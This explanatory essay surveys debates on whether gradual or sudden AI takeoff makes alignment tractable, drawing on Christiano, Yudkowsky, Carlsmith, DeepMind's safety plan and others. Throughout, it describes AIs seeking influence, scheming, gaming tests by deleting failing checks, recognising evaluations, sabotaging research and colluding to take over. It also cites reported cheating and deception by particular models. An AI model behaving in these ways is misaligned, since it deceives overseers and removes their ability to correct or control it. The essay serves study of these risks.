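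Test results could also be misleading at any takeoff speed. Soares notes that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee any more likely to remove its own hunger once it understands genetics. In the same way, AIs could keep improving on alignment tests while the underlying problem remained.

Losing any chance to repair a failure depends on the jump being sudden. The simultaneous failure of safeguards also largely depends on suddenness, because in a gradual takeoff the weakest would probably fail first, while the others still held. The gap between the systems researchers test and the system that endangers people requires a large step in ability, but that step could take a week or a year.

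Soares considers alignment, on a purely technical level, a normal problem of mastering a scientific field rather than an extraordinarily difficult one. It is made harder, he thinks, because people probably have to master the field before they have spent much time working with general AIs. He is pessimistic mainly because he thinks almost nobody is working on the hard parts. Gradual progress would do a lot to make up for the lack of experience if the intermediate systems were similar enough to later ones to learn from. It would help with the neglect of the hard parts only if researchers used the intermediate systems to work on them.

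Supervision matters as well as speed. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the argument, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AIs will act on their own and how closely people will supervise them. Close supervision could let people correct an AI's aims as its abilities grow, but the aims of an AI that learned mostly on its own could drift even in a slow takeoff. The review's author ends up mostly pessimistic.

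Soares admits that his model is hard to test. He expects AIs to behave well before a sharp left turn, so he learns little from their good behaviour, and he thinks he has already seen most of the advance warning he expects. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AIs pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He can't specify those thresholds but hopes to recognise them when he sees them, which gives critics few specific predictions to test. A gradual version of his claim would be easier to check, because researchers could look for alignment falling a little further behind ability with each new model.

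## The case that gradual progress makes alignment tractable

People who find gradual progress reassuring expect most alignment problems to appear first in AI systems too weak to do irreparable harm. Developers could then fix the problems and use the repaired systems to help build and check the next ones. Christiano made the best-known argument that AI will progress gradually enough for this, although he doesn't think gradual progress guarantees success.

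### Why a weaker version should come first

Christiano claims that before anyone builds a general reasoner, somebody will build a slightly worse one. He also expects the slightly worse AI to transform the world by itself, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would. He thinks a weaker AI will make the world economy grow by perhaps 50 percent a year before any AI can make it grow by 100 percent. He expects years, rather than months or decades, to separate the two.

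In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano traces most of the disagreement to what happens before anyone builds powerful AI. As he understands them, his opponents think something makes weak AI far less useful, so they picture a world much like 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

If weak systems are valuable, developers will compete to improve them, which should leave few opportunities for a sudden jump in capability. Suppose an AI could do most of a company's accounts but still needed an accountant to check them. Firms would pay for it as soon as it worked, then pay for improvements that removed the accountant's remaining tasks one by one. A jump would require a large improvement that all those firms had overlooked. One reader of Christiano's essay argued that developers are always pushing against the limit of what they can achieve across trade-offs,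 such as that between how widely a system applies and how fast it runs, and that this limit probably moves slowly and continuously. Christiano accepted this as an accurate summary.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, explains in more detail why heavy investment tends to smooth progress. Researchers divide a large goal into smaller problems. If the goal requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as the bottleneck. If the problems are alternative routes to the same goal, overall progress is the sum of many partly independent contributions, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out. For example, if a hundred independent projects each contribute one unit on average, with a standard deviation of one, the total will be about 100, give or take 10. Researchers also pick the easiest improvements first,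 so large ones become harder to find.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that this argument assumes a small difference in technology produces a small difference in effect. A system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's ability. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, contained little that was new in AI but broke the trend in Go performance. He also asks which company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value.

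The Amazon example is weak because customers can all choose a shop that is only slightly better, so its rivals' small market shares don't show that its service improved suddenly. AlphaGo is a better example because it concerns ability directly. But computer Go was a small field, and Christiano's argument is about goals that many people are paying to reach. His argument should hold better for general AI, which attracts billions of dollars a year, unless some cheap and important idea remains undiscovered.

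Another reader pointed out that von Neumann was vastly better at science than an ordinary person, though his brain was about the same size. In what is evidently his reply, Christiano conceded that his answer to the chimpanzee comparison works less well here, because evolution came closer to selecting people for technical talent than it did chimpanzees. He then compared von Neumann's advantage to making a car 50 percent faster. He found that the land speed record had risen by that much about every eight years, much more often than he expected. If information technology improves ten times faster than cars did, AI might go from ordinary ability to von Neumann's in under ten months. Christiano reported this result even though he had come to think the analogy was poor.

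Christiano expects an intelligence explosion, and put the chance that there would be none at only about 10 to 20 percent. Before his later revision, he gave about a 30 percent chance to a takeoff that was fast by his four-year output test, and 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind Yudkowsky describes. He also warned that even in a slow takeoff people "could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance".

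### From small steps to working alignment

According to *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, one reason to think a slow takeoff is safer is that people could experiment with weaker AIs before any AI could cause a catastrophe. Suppose an AI that writes software learns to delete the tests its program fails instead of fixing the program. A customer complains, the developer changes the training, and engineers check every later version for the same trick. If AI capabilities jumped suddenly instead, the first AI to cheat this way might also be the first that could hide it from everyone.

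In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they therefore can't learn from earlier experiments and failures. He says Yudkowsky often conflates these two claims. Christiano thinks researchers can almost certainly use controlled conditions to study reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its developers measure success. He also cautions that nobody has made sure alignment is soluble, because researchers took it up for its importance, whereas they usually choose problems that look just within reach. The optimistic case also depends heavily on how much the lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.

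Small steps also make it easier for one generation of AI to help supervise the next. People have trouble judging the work of a system more capable than they are, just as most people cannot tell whether one of AlphaGo's moves is good. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people find flaws in such work. In one version, two copies of a model criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge, so that if one slips in a subtle error, the other has a reason to point it out and explain it. They think this help could let overseers handle a moderately more capable AI, even if the method would fail against a superintelligence. That may be enough if each generation is only moderately more capable than the last, because an aligned system can help to align its successor.

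A long chain of handovers from one AI generation to the next has many points at which it can fail. If each handover had a 99 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that twenty in a row would all succeed would be about 82 percent (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). At 95 percent each, it would be about 36 percent. Real handovers aren't independent, and people who catch a bad one can go back and repeat it. Smaller steps should also be safer. Still, the calculation shows that gradual progress helps only if errors are found before the next generation inherits them.

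Shah and colleagues add that containing a misaligned AI is no substitute for aligning it. Monitoring and restricted access might stop it from doing severe harm, but they wouldn't make it try its best to align the next one. It could also sabotage the research it was doing, and people find it hard to check novel research.

If progress is gradual, the world should also be paying attention when the dangerous systems arrive. Christiano expected it to become obvious well beforehand that AI would transform the world, which would give policymakers time to understand it and researchers time to try different approaches to safety. AIs about as good as people at engineering and research could also do much of the alignment work if they existed for several years before vastly superhuman ones.

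But a danger that grows slowly may be easier to ignore. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a fast takeoff to switching on a particle collider or setting off the first atomic bomb, where everybody can see the threshold and has a reason to check the risks before crossing it. In a slow takeoff, researchers may take each small step without evaluating the risk again. The essay presents this as a guess based on very few examples, but the guess is plausible.

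A reader of Christiano's essay objected that in a slow takeoff, the first aligned AI may have to compete with powerful misaligned AIs that companies have already deployed, and stay safe while doing so. In a fast takeoff, it would have only human opponents, so it would need just enough ability to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Someone agreed in a reply that neither kind of takeoff is strictly easier, because some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast.

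### What ordinary developers would fix anyway

Customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions or invents results, so companies have commercial reasons to work on parts of alignment. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that this changes what people worried about catastrophe should work on.

In a fast takeoff, Shlegeris wrote, the risk that AI will seize power never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing. People motivated by that risk would then do most of the alignment research, and they would work like ordinary scientists trying to solve a technical problem. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear early in commercial products, and industry works on them. He described the specialists as being in a strange collaboration across time with a much larger number of future developers, who will have to align their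 own powerful systems but may not be careful enough or plan far enough ahead. To choose a research project, the specialists then have to predict what will be obvious to those developers, and when.

As a result, Shlegeris had come to see several well-known alignment proposals differently. One was Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which people use copies of an AI to work out better answers than it gives alone, then train a new AI to give those answers directly. Shlegeris now thought developers would obviously do simple versions of this, since anyone with a system that answers questions will ask it for help evaluating the next one. He summed this up, with what he admitted was slight exaggeration, as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal". He was less sure that developers would push such methods to their limits, and he thought specialists could still contribute there.

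John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed that problems would appear early in a slow takeoff but denied that the danger would become more obvious. He argued that developers will by default train their systems to conceal problems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and a hidden fault does not lower the rating. The systems that look most successful will therefore tend to be those whose faults nobody can see.

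One respondent cited Facebook's news feed, which most machine learning researchers already agreed was optimized for clicks in a way people disliked. The respondent expected users of AI to notice similar misalignment, and small AI catastrophes to alert them too. Wentworth answered that Facebook had changed its measure of success because people were unhappy with the old one. Echo chambers lasted longer because users saw nothing wrong with their own feeds, but other people noticed and complained. He argued that the problems that survive are those that nobody notices or connects with the feed, and that fixing visible faults can even create hidden ones. For instance, Facebook tried to reduce misinformation by promoting official versions of events, which were themselves often wrong in ways that were much harder to detect.

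Wentworth's objection is strongest where a fault costs the customer nothing. If AI-written code passes review but fails six months later, the company loses money and has a reason to look for the cause. If an AI behaves well only because it is too weak to gain from behaving badly, nobody loses anything yet, so no customer will pay to fix the problem. Commercial pressure should therefore make products reliable, but not necessarily aligned. Shlegeris's advice to look for what industry will neglect still holds, and hidden motives are a good candidate. His expectation that takeover risk will become more obvious is harder to defend against this objection.

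Industry's fixes might also be too specific to help. Another commenter imagined a programmer who corrects a simulated self-driving car with 1,001 patches, including a slight preference for looking at street signs. The car would behave reasonably most of the time, but none of the patches would help anyone align a more general AI.

### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind's plan covers AI up to roughly the level of the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical work. Much of the plan depends on what Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI abilities will increase fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to these inputs.

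The argument that gradual progress makes alignment tractable allows for some surprises. A model shouldn't go from completely incapable to reliable at a task in one step, though a smaller jump might be manageable. Surprises also have to be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and confined to narrow abilities. For example, an AI that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws might still be too poor at long-term planning to carry out an attack.

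Continuous progress lets the company test its methods on successive models and find mistaken assumptions as abilities grow. The company can also prepare for abilities that the next few increases in scale could plausibly bring. For example, it can strengthen the isolated environments in which models run before any model can copy itself out of them. The plan leaves superintelligence and AIs that edit their own internal parameters to later research, because the company expects people to see these risks coming.

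It also postpones the risk that an AI's goals will drift as it learns new concepts while in use. Shah and colleagues thought AI still lagged well behind people at this kind of learning, citing ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. They recommended watching for improvement. Scores on the original puzzles have since risen a great deal, which weakens one of the reasons for postponing the problem, though it doesn't show that goals will drift.

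Shah and colleagues have fairly good evidence for continuity on broad measures of ability. They cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that the model needed. Results on single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent in one step. One was GPT-3's performance on a set of mathematical word problems, where the larger model used more than ten times the computing power of the smaller one.

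Scoring methods can also make smooth progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its score rises from about 11 percent to about 60 percent (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 and 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't remove the problem. Users usually care whether the whole answer is right, and researchers may find the smoother measure only after the jump has surprised them.

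If automated researchers greatly increase the research effort, AI abilities can rise very quickly even if progress is gradual relative to that effort. Safety work would then have to speed up as well, and Shah and colleagues expect to need AI for much of it. They think AI will at first accelerate safety research about as much as it accelerates other AI research, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. They don't claim to know whether this will last.

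If progress is less predictable than Shah and colleagues assume, they say developers will need wider safety margins. Emergency efforts might deal with a few surprises, but they are too expensive as a general strategy, and with enough unpredictability nobody could afford adequate protection. A surprise could also come from outside the company if somebody found a cheap way to get much more out of models already on sale. Users everywhere would then suddenly have access to abilities that no one had tested for safety. Shah and colleagues think a jump straight from the chatbots of 2025 to an AI that could replace all human work would very likely involve some major problem they had failed to foresee. If an entirely new way of building AI replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate, and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

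## Pessimism and optimism that do not depend on takeoff speed

Some people would expect disaster even from a smooth, ten-year takeoff. They think that training rewards good behaviour without determining a system's goals, that nobody can yet identify those goals by examining the system's internal workings, and that competition will push companies and governments to rely on AI anyway. Ten years would not automatically solve any of these problems. Yudkowsky and Harms also say their argument does not depend on a fast takeoff, but Christiano, who expects gradual progress, gives the most detailed account of a slow failure.

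### Two ways to fail slowly

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano doubts that a malicious AI will surprise its creators and quickly defeat everyone. He worries more about the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he should, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well.

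Christiano expects machine learning to serve measurable goals far better than goals that are hard to measure, because it works by trial and error on an enormous scale. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safe. At first the AI would do this by reducing crime, but eventually it would hide failures and suppress complaints because that would be easier. People could fix such measures for a while, but later the fixes would become too complicated for them to work out. They would then need AI to design the fixes, and that AI would also pursue a measurable goal. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but they would be getting richer, and they might never all agree that things had gone off course. Any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

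Some recent evidence suggests that progress on hard-to-measure goals lags behind progress on easily measured ones. Jan Leike, an alignment lead at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that his team had made little progress on difficult "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear way to score an answer, although much of its oversight research in 2025 was about them. He doesn't know why. Christiano's story depends on a gap of this kind, though one team's disappointing year doesn't establish that it is permanent.

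The other failure Christiano describes involves AIs with aims that nobody intended. Training tries a great many variations and keeps those that score well. An AI that seeks influence would score well, because performing well leads people to trust it and use it more widely. Similarly, an ambitious junior official may do excellent work for years to get promoted, and a manager who promotes people for excellent work will keep rewarding that ambition.

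Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs. Many different aims would give an AI a reason to seek influence, while the intended aim is narrow. But training changes a system in small steps, so it might acquire roughly the right aims before it was capable enough to gain from seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

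These influence-seeking AIs would behave well as long as people could recover from their misbehaviour. Eventually so much would depend on AI that society could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war or serious cyberattack might then make a few systems fail, which would disrupt others. The influence-seekers would no longer gain by cooperating, so they would all have reason to stop at about the same time, even if they had not planned it together. Smaller accidents might warn people earlier, but if developers became good at catching small failures, there might be no medium-sized failure to provoke a larger response.

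Takeoff speed still matters to Christiano, who thinks faster progress makes both problems worse. He thinks that in a fast enough takeoff they would occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world. He says he is scared even if there are several years.

More time would help if researchers used it to learn what goals their systems have. Developers have a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but Soares points out in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares language models with aeroplanes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). A satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades, whereas an aeroplane's designers could probably explain fairly soon why it reliably pitches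 left in unusually low air pressure. Soares accepts that researchers can probably work out what is happening inside AIs but objects that this research is slow, so a decade of successful research would answer much of his objection.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control to AIs that follow instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because voters and consumers make deliberate choices, and partly because institutions need people to function. About 60 percent of US output pays for labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Harmful ideologies have needed living followers to spread them, which has limited the damage they could do.

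AI could remove the need for human workers by doing their work better and more cheaply. A company that insists on human decisions would lose business to one that doesn't, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. All of this could happen even if each AI followed its instructions perfectly.

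People might be comfortable for much of this process. Suppose ordinary people decide how to spend 70 of the 100 units an economy produces. If output grows to 2,000 units and their share falls to 7 percent, they control 140 units. They are twice as rich but have a tenth of their former share of economic power. Wages may not give much warning either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

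The government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it protects people's economic position by relying more on their political influence. The companies could weaken that influence too by spending their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising.

The comparison with oil states supports a weaker conclusion than permanent disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one, so institutions can outlast some of the incentives that created them. Obedient AIs could also help people keep their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. These delegates would be useful only while institutions still had a reason to listen to them.

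Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people might be unable to reverse the process once they have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, the AIs could stop them, and almost everyone doing anything, by which he mostly means the AIs, would oppose the reversal. Truly obedient AIs wouldn't oppose it, so irreversibility requires either imperfect alignment or powerful people who profit from the new arrangement.

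*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If AI stalled while companies and governments still needed people for a third of their work, those people would still have considerable bargaining power. Gradual disempowerment can happen at almost any speed, but only if AI becomes good enough to replace nearly everyone.

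Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence what governments do. Their argument would look weak if AI did most of the work for many years and voters could still change policy as easily as before. Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that aligning an individual AI is easy, since Kulveit and colleagues say only that doing so is not enough.

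### Reading and adjusting an AI

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Their central argument, which Belrose had explained earlier that year in *AI pause will likely backfire*, is that developers have more direct access to a neural network than parents and teachers have to a child's brain. Developers can read and change every number in the network, and they can reset it and repeat an experiment exactly. Parents and teachers can influence a child only from outside, because nobody can observe or adjust most of the brain's 100 trillion connections.

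Training uses this access. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on the training examples. Gradient descent then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats many times. In symbols, each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest, and η scales the size of the step.

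Belrose argues that an AI could hardly hide a murder plot from this process. The plot wouldn't earn the AI better ratings, and gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, so training would probably dismantle it. She also notes that evolution gave people fairly reliable traits, such as empathy and parental instinct, through reward signals simple enough to fit in the genome, and that developers can use much more sophisticated ones. Byrnes replies that nobody knows what those signals are, and that training AI on the opinions of adults, as developers do, is quite different.

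The more important difficulty is that the loss L measures only what the model does on the training examples. If a loyal model and a scheming one give the same answers to all of them, L is the same for both, and the result depends on which model gradient descent reaches more easily. Belrose assumes that scheming is unnecessary for the model's performance. In Christiano's story, the AI performs well because it wants influence, so removing that desire would make its score worse. Researchers can't tell which account is right just by having access to the weights, but they can use that access to investigate.

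Byrnes also objects that the argument may not apply to AIs that developers train very differently from today's language models. A person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily erase it. An AI that learned continually, as people do, might keep one too. It would also change during every experiment, which would make the results harder to rely on. Belrose replied beneath Byrnes's essay that her case requires only that developers adjust the AI's internals directly, and that the AI need not resemble a language model. If developers relied on incentives or instructions instead, her argument would no longer apply. A model that kept a hostile plan through extensive training by direct adjustment would be evidence against the argument itself.

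Another commenter accepted much of the optimism but wanted a proper argument that a chain of handovers from one aligned AI to the next would work. Without one, the commenter thought a risk estimate below 1 percent was too low. This is a fair criticism, because access to a model's weights doesn't show developers which answers to reward once the model knows more than they do.

Even an easy alignment method protects people only from the AIs of developers who use it. Byrnes expects that somebody will build an AI whose only goal is to win a war or make money, and that others will think it unethical to build only obedient AIs. Leike concedes that it would be "pretty easy" to train an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Byrnes says that whether well-behaved AIs could contain the others would depend on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence. He leans towards pessimism but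 thinks reasonable people can disagree.

Belrose is only partly an example of optimism that doesn't depend on takeoff speed. She doesn't mention speed in her technical argument, but she thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from fast takeoffs, and she is confident that slow takeoff is the default. Her low estimate of the risk therefore depends on her forecast of a slow takeoff as well as on her view of training.

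### Values from human text

Language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. According to Byrnes, who is no optimist, a model at this stage imitates people because of how it works, without having imitation as a goal. He thinks most of a language model's inclinations come from this stage rather than from later training. If so, a model will tend to give advice as people do, with ordinary moral assumptions. Some optimists conclude that language models get roughly human values by default, however quickly they improve.

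Current models lend this some support. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the public version of a memo for Anthropic staff, describes most language models as "pretty well aligned". Its author compared what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would want if each knew more and reflected for longer, and thought the choice between them would be close. The author still considers alignment hard and unsolved.

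Human writing includes cruelty and deceit as well as good advice. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. People wrote about it, and their writing became training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies can now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. A model trained on human text can therefore take on many characters, and later training has to bring out a suitable one and keep it in place.

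Even an AI with a typical human character might not be safe enough. Belrose herself says that many people are selfish when they can get away with it, and a superintelligence could get away with almost anything.

Developers have also added much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and can pull it away from imitating human text. Leike recalls that early models with a lot of this training behaved worryingly: Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and its o3 lied a lot. Training on human text had evidently not fixed these models' behaviour very firmly. But developers later reduced much of the misbehaviour, so reinforcement learning had not made it impossible to correct.

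### When safety work speeds up too

A faster takeoff is less alarming if AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. Suppose that at today's pace, solving alignment would take 10 more years and building superintelligence would take 12. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, alignment takes 2 years and superintelligence takes 2.4, so alignment is still solved first. If alignment would take 14 years at today's pace, it would be solved too late at either speed.

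More generally, let A be the alignment work that remains and a the rate at which people and AIs do it, and let C and c be the same quantities for capabilities. Alignment is ready in time if A/a < C/c, or equivalently if a/c > A/C. Multiplying both rates by five leaves a/c unchanged, so speeding up both kinds of work equally does not change whether alignment is ready in time.

The argument works only if the speed-ups are equal. If AI makes alignment research only three times faster in the first example, the research takes 3.3 years and misses the deadline. It also misses the deadline if one of the ten years is work that nobody can speed up, because the other nine shrink to 1.8 and the total is 2.8. The argument depends on how much of alignment research AI can do, and how well.

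Leike gave one reason for optimism when he told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. People could then let AI do much of the research and check the results. In *Alignment is not solved*, he adds that people need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. He thinks they could still read and understand such an AI's work.

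His confidence comes partly from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. For example, the audited model might face shutdown unless it harms somebody. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. After some fairly simple additions to training, what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment fell to almost zero. Leike's team also checked whether its models were merely recognising the tests. For Opus 4.5, it removed a dataset that had made the model more likely to suspect it was being tested, and the final model was less suspicious and less misaligned.

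Leike calls the audits very imperfect, though he knows of nothing better. He says his team is still working "on easy mode" because people can understand what today's models write, and he considers the alignment of superintelligence unsolved. It would undermine his case if misalignment rose again as reinforcement learning grew, or if models turned out to have done well on audits because they recognized the tests. A sudden jump in capabilities would also undermine it, because he relies on automated researchers emerging through small improvements. He worries that once AI does most AI research, there may not be much time left.

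A reader replied to Leike that automated researchers may all make the same mistakes. Human researchers correct one another partly because separate groups make different mistakes. If five independent reviewers each miss a certain flaw 20 percent of the time, all five will miss it about 0.03 percent of the time (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If the reviewers are copies of one model and always miss the same things, the figure stays at 20 percent. Adding copies makes research faster but doesn't add independent checks.

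Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on OpenAI's alignment team, presents the race as two rising lines in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). Models become better aligned as they become more capable, he writes, but not fast enough for the growing stakes. A model that makes half as many serious mistakes is no safer if each mistake can do four times as much damage. Barak wants alignment to improve faster. He expects AI to help but denies that current models are aligned well enough to take over the work, since he thinks alignment needs many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea. In the meantime, companies will keep giving AI more responsibility.

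Barak thought the best news was that alignment kept improving after models had passed the level at which people could reliably supervise them. He credited this partly to the absence of significant scheming or collusion, which let developers use models to monitor other models. He was describing the models of early 2026, and he added that if models began to scheme, their awareness of their situation would make it hard to measure their alignment, let alone improve it.

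The ratio can also support pessimism. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that alignment work is about 10 to 20 percent done and not on track to finish before superintelligence. The essay recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time. Both would help, because people can change how much of their effort goes into safety. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on that effort. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he puts the existential risk from misalignment at 7 percent if there is political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety.

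### What the views have in common

People can set takeoff speed aside only if they already have a firm opinion about what training produces. Belrose thinks gradient descent shapes an AI's aims as well as its behaviour, so methods that work on today's models should mostly transfer to stronger ones. If Christiano is right about influence-seekers, good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave, and ten years of it would not be much more reassuring than one. *Gradual Disempowerment* is a partial exception, because its firm claim is about institutions and could be true even if every AI were obedient.

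Someone who is unsure whether lessons transfer has more reason to care about speed, because a slow takeoff would leave time to find out.

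## Whether "only one try" requires a sudden jump

Pessimists often say that humanity will get only one try at aligning an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. People who expect gradual progress tend to answer that many weaker AIs will come first, so developers will get many tries. Both can be right, because the second group is including attempts to align the weaker AIs.

Yudkowsky made the claim famous in point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. Carlsmith (2024) quotes the point at length in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*. Yudkowsky writes that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, or everybody dies. His examples of dangerous AIs include one that can design microscopic machines and pay somebody to put the ingredients together, one that can manipulate people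 as though they were machinery, and one that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first, but nobody can learn from the fatal mistake itself. If people could go back four years after each disaster and start again, he thinks they would find out which ideas worked within a hundred years, which would allow about 25 attempts.

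The full argument needs four premises:

1. Somebody will eventually run an AI that could kill or disempower everyone if it tried.
2. If it does so, nobody will be able to undo the result.
3. Until then, everything developers know about alignment will come from AIs that could not have succeeded.
4. The dangerous AI will differ from the earlier ones so much that the earlier lessons will not be enough.

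If all four claims are true, alignment will probably fail the first time it matters. The first three mean that a failure at the critical level is permanent, and they make up most of point 3. Yudkowsky argues for the fourth elsewhere in the list.

Suppose an AI needs an ability of 100 on some scale to defeat humanity. If ability rises one point at a time, the last safe AI scores 99 and the first dangerous one scores 100. If ability jumps, the last safe AI might score 40 and the first dangerous one 300. Either way, there is a first dangerous AI, its victory would be permanent, and all earlier experience comes from AIs below 100. A jump affects only the fourth premise, which is much easier to believe about a step from 40 to 300 than from 99 to 100.

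In these terms, Christiano objects to treating the first three premises as if they established an extreme version of the fourth, in which the earlier lessons are useless.

The threshold may also be blurred, since Carlsmith points out that a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability. If five successive AIs had a 1, 5, 20, 50 and 90 percent chance of winning and each one tried, there would be about a 75 percent chance that the first three all failed (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75), giving people three alarming lessons. A jump from 1 to 90 percent would remove most of those lessons. But an AI that knows it has only a 20 percent chance might wait, so gradual progress produces survivable takeover attempts only if some AIs are impatient or misjudge their chances.

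### Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage

Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote his essay, thinks a critical try need not be frightening. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets no second try if it is poisoned, but it almost certainly isn't. People can also get difficult things right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones, as they did before landing on the moon. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that developers can't practise like this, and he treats that as separate from the claim that failure is permanent.

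Developers who have no idea how to prevent scheming will still survive if training happens not to produce AIs that scheme for power. But they would be taking a terrible risk if they had no good reason to expect that outcome from training.

Carlsmith then asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He defines it as the first point at which AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, and distinguishes four ways they could get one.

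A single AI might become able to take over without help from any other. (Carlsmith counts copies of a model that work towards the same goal as one AI.) He thinks it isn't obvious that any AI will gain this ability, and that people should try to prevent it by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI. Gradual progress can remove this kind of critical try, because if every AI is only slightly more capable than its rivals, perhaps none will ever be able to defeat all the others and humanity too. That would be much harder to achieve if one AI started far ahead or could quickly copy and improve itself.

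However, the AIs that restrain a dangerous AI could cooperate with it. People might need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to monitor an assistant whose work they can't understand. If AIs B, C and D are all that restrains AI A, the four could take over together. Carlsmith thinks AIs will probably be able to do this eventually if development continues unabated. A gradual takeoff delays this at best, and a long one gives companies and armies more time to deploy AIs widely.

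People could delay it further by relying on tools that don't pursue goals, or on defences whose workings they can verify. They could also stop the AIs from communicating privately, since B, C and D don't need to be able to plot with A to restrain it. Carlsmith doubts that this would work for long against highly superintelligent AIs in settings that people can't follow. He also suggests a comparison with people. Nobody could take over the world alone today, but some groups could take over their own countries, and it would be useful to know how far good motives stop them.

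One reader distrusted this whole way of reasoning. Someone decades ago, the reader argued, might have been alarmed to hear that everyone in 2024 would depend on a phone AI for directions to the grocery store, but nobody worries that Siri will suddenly send us all the wrong way. A reply conceded that Siri can't coordinate in a threatening way, but added that by the time AIs can, people may understand them well enough not to worry.

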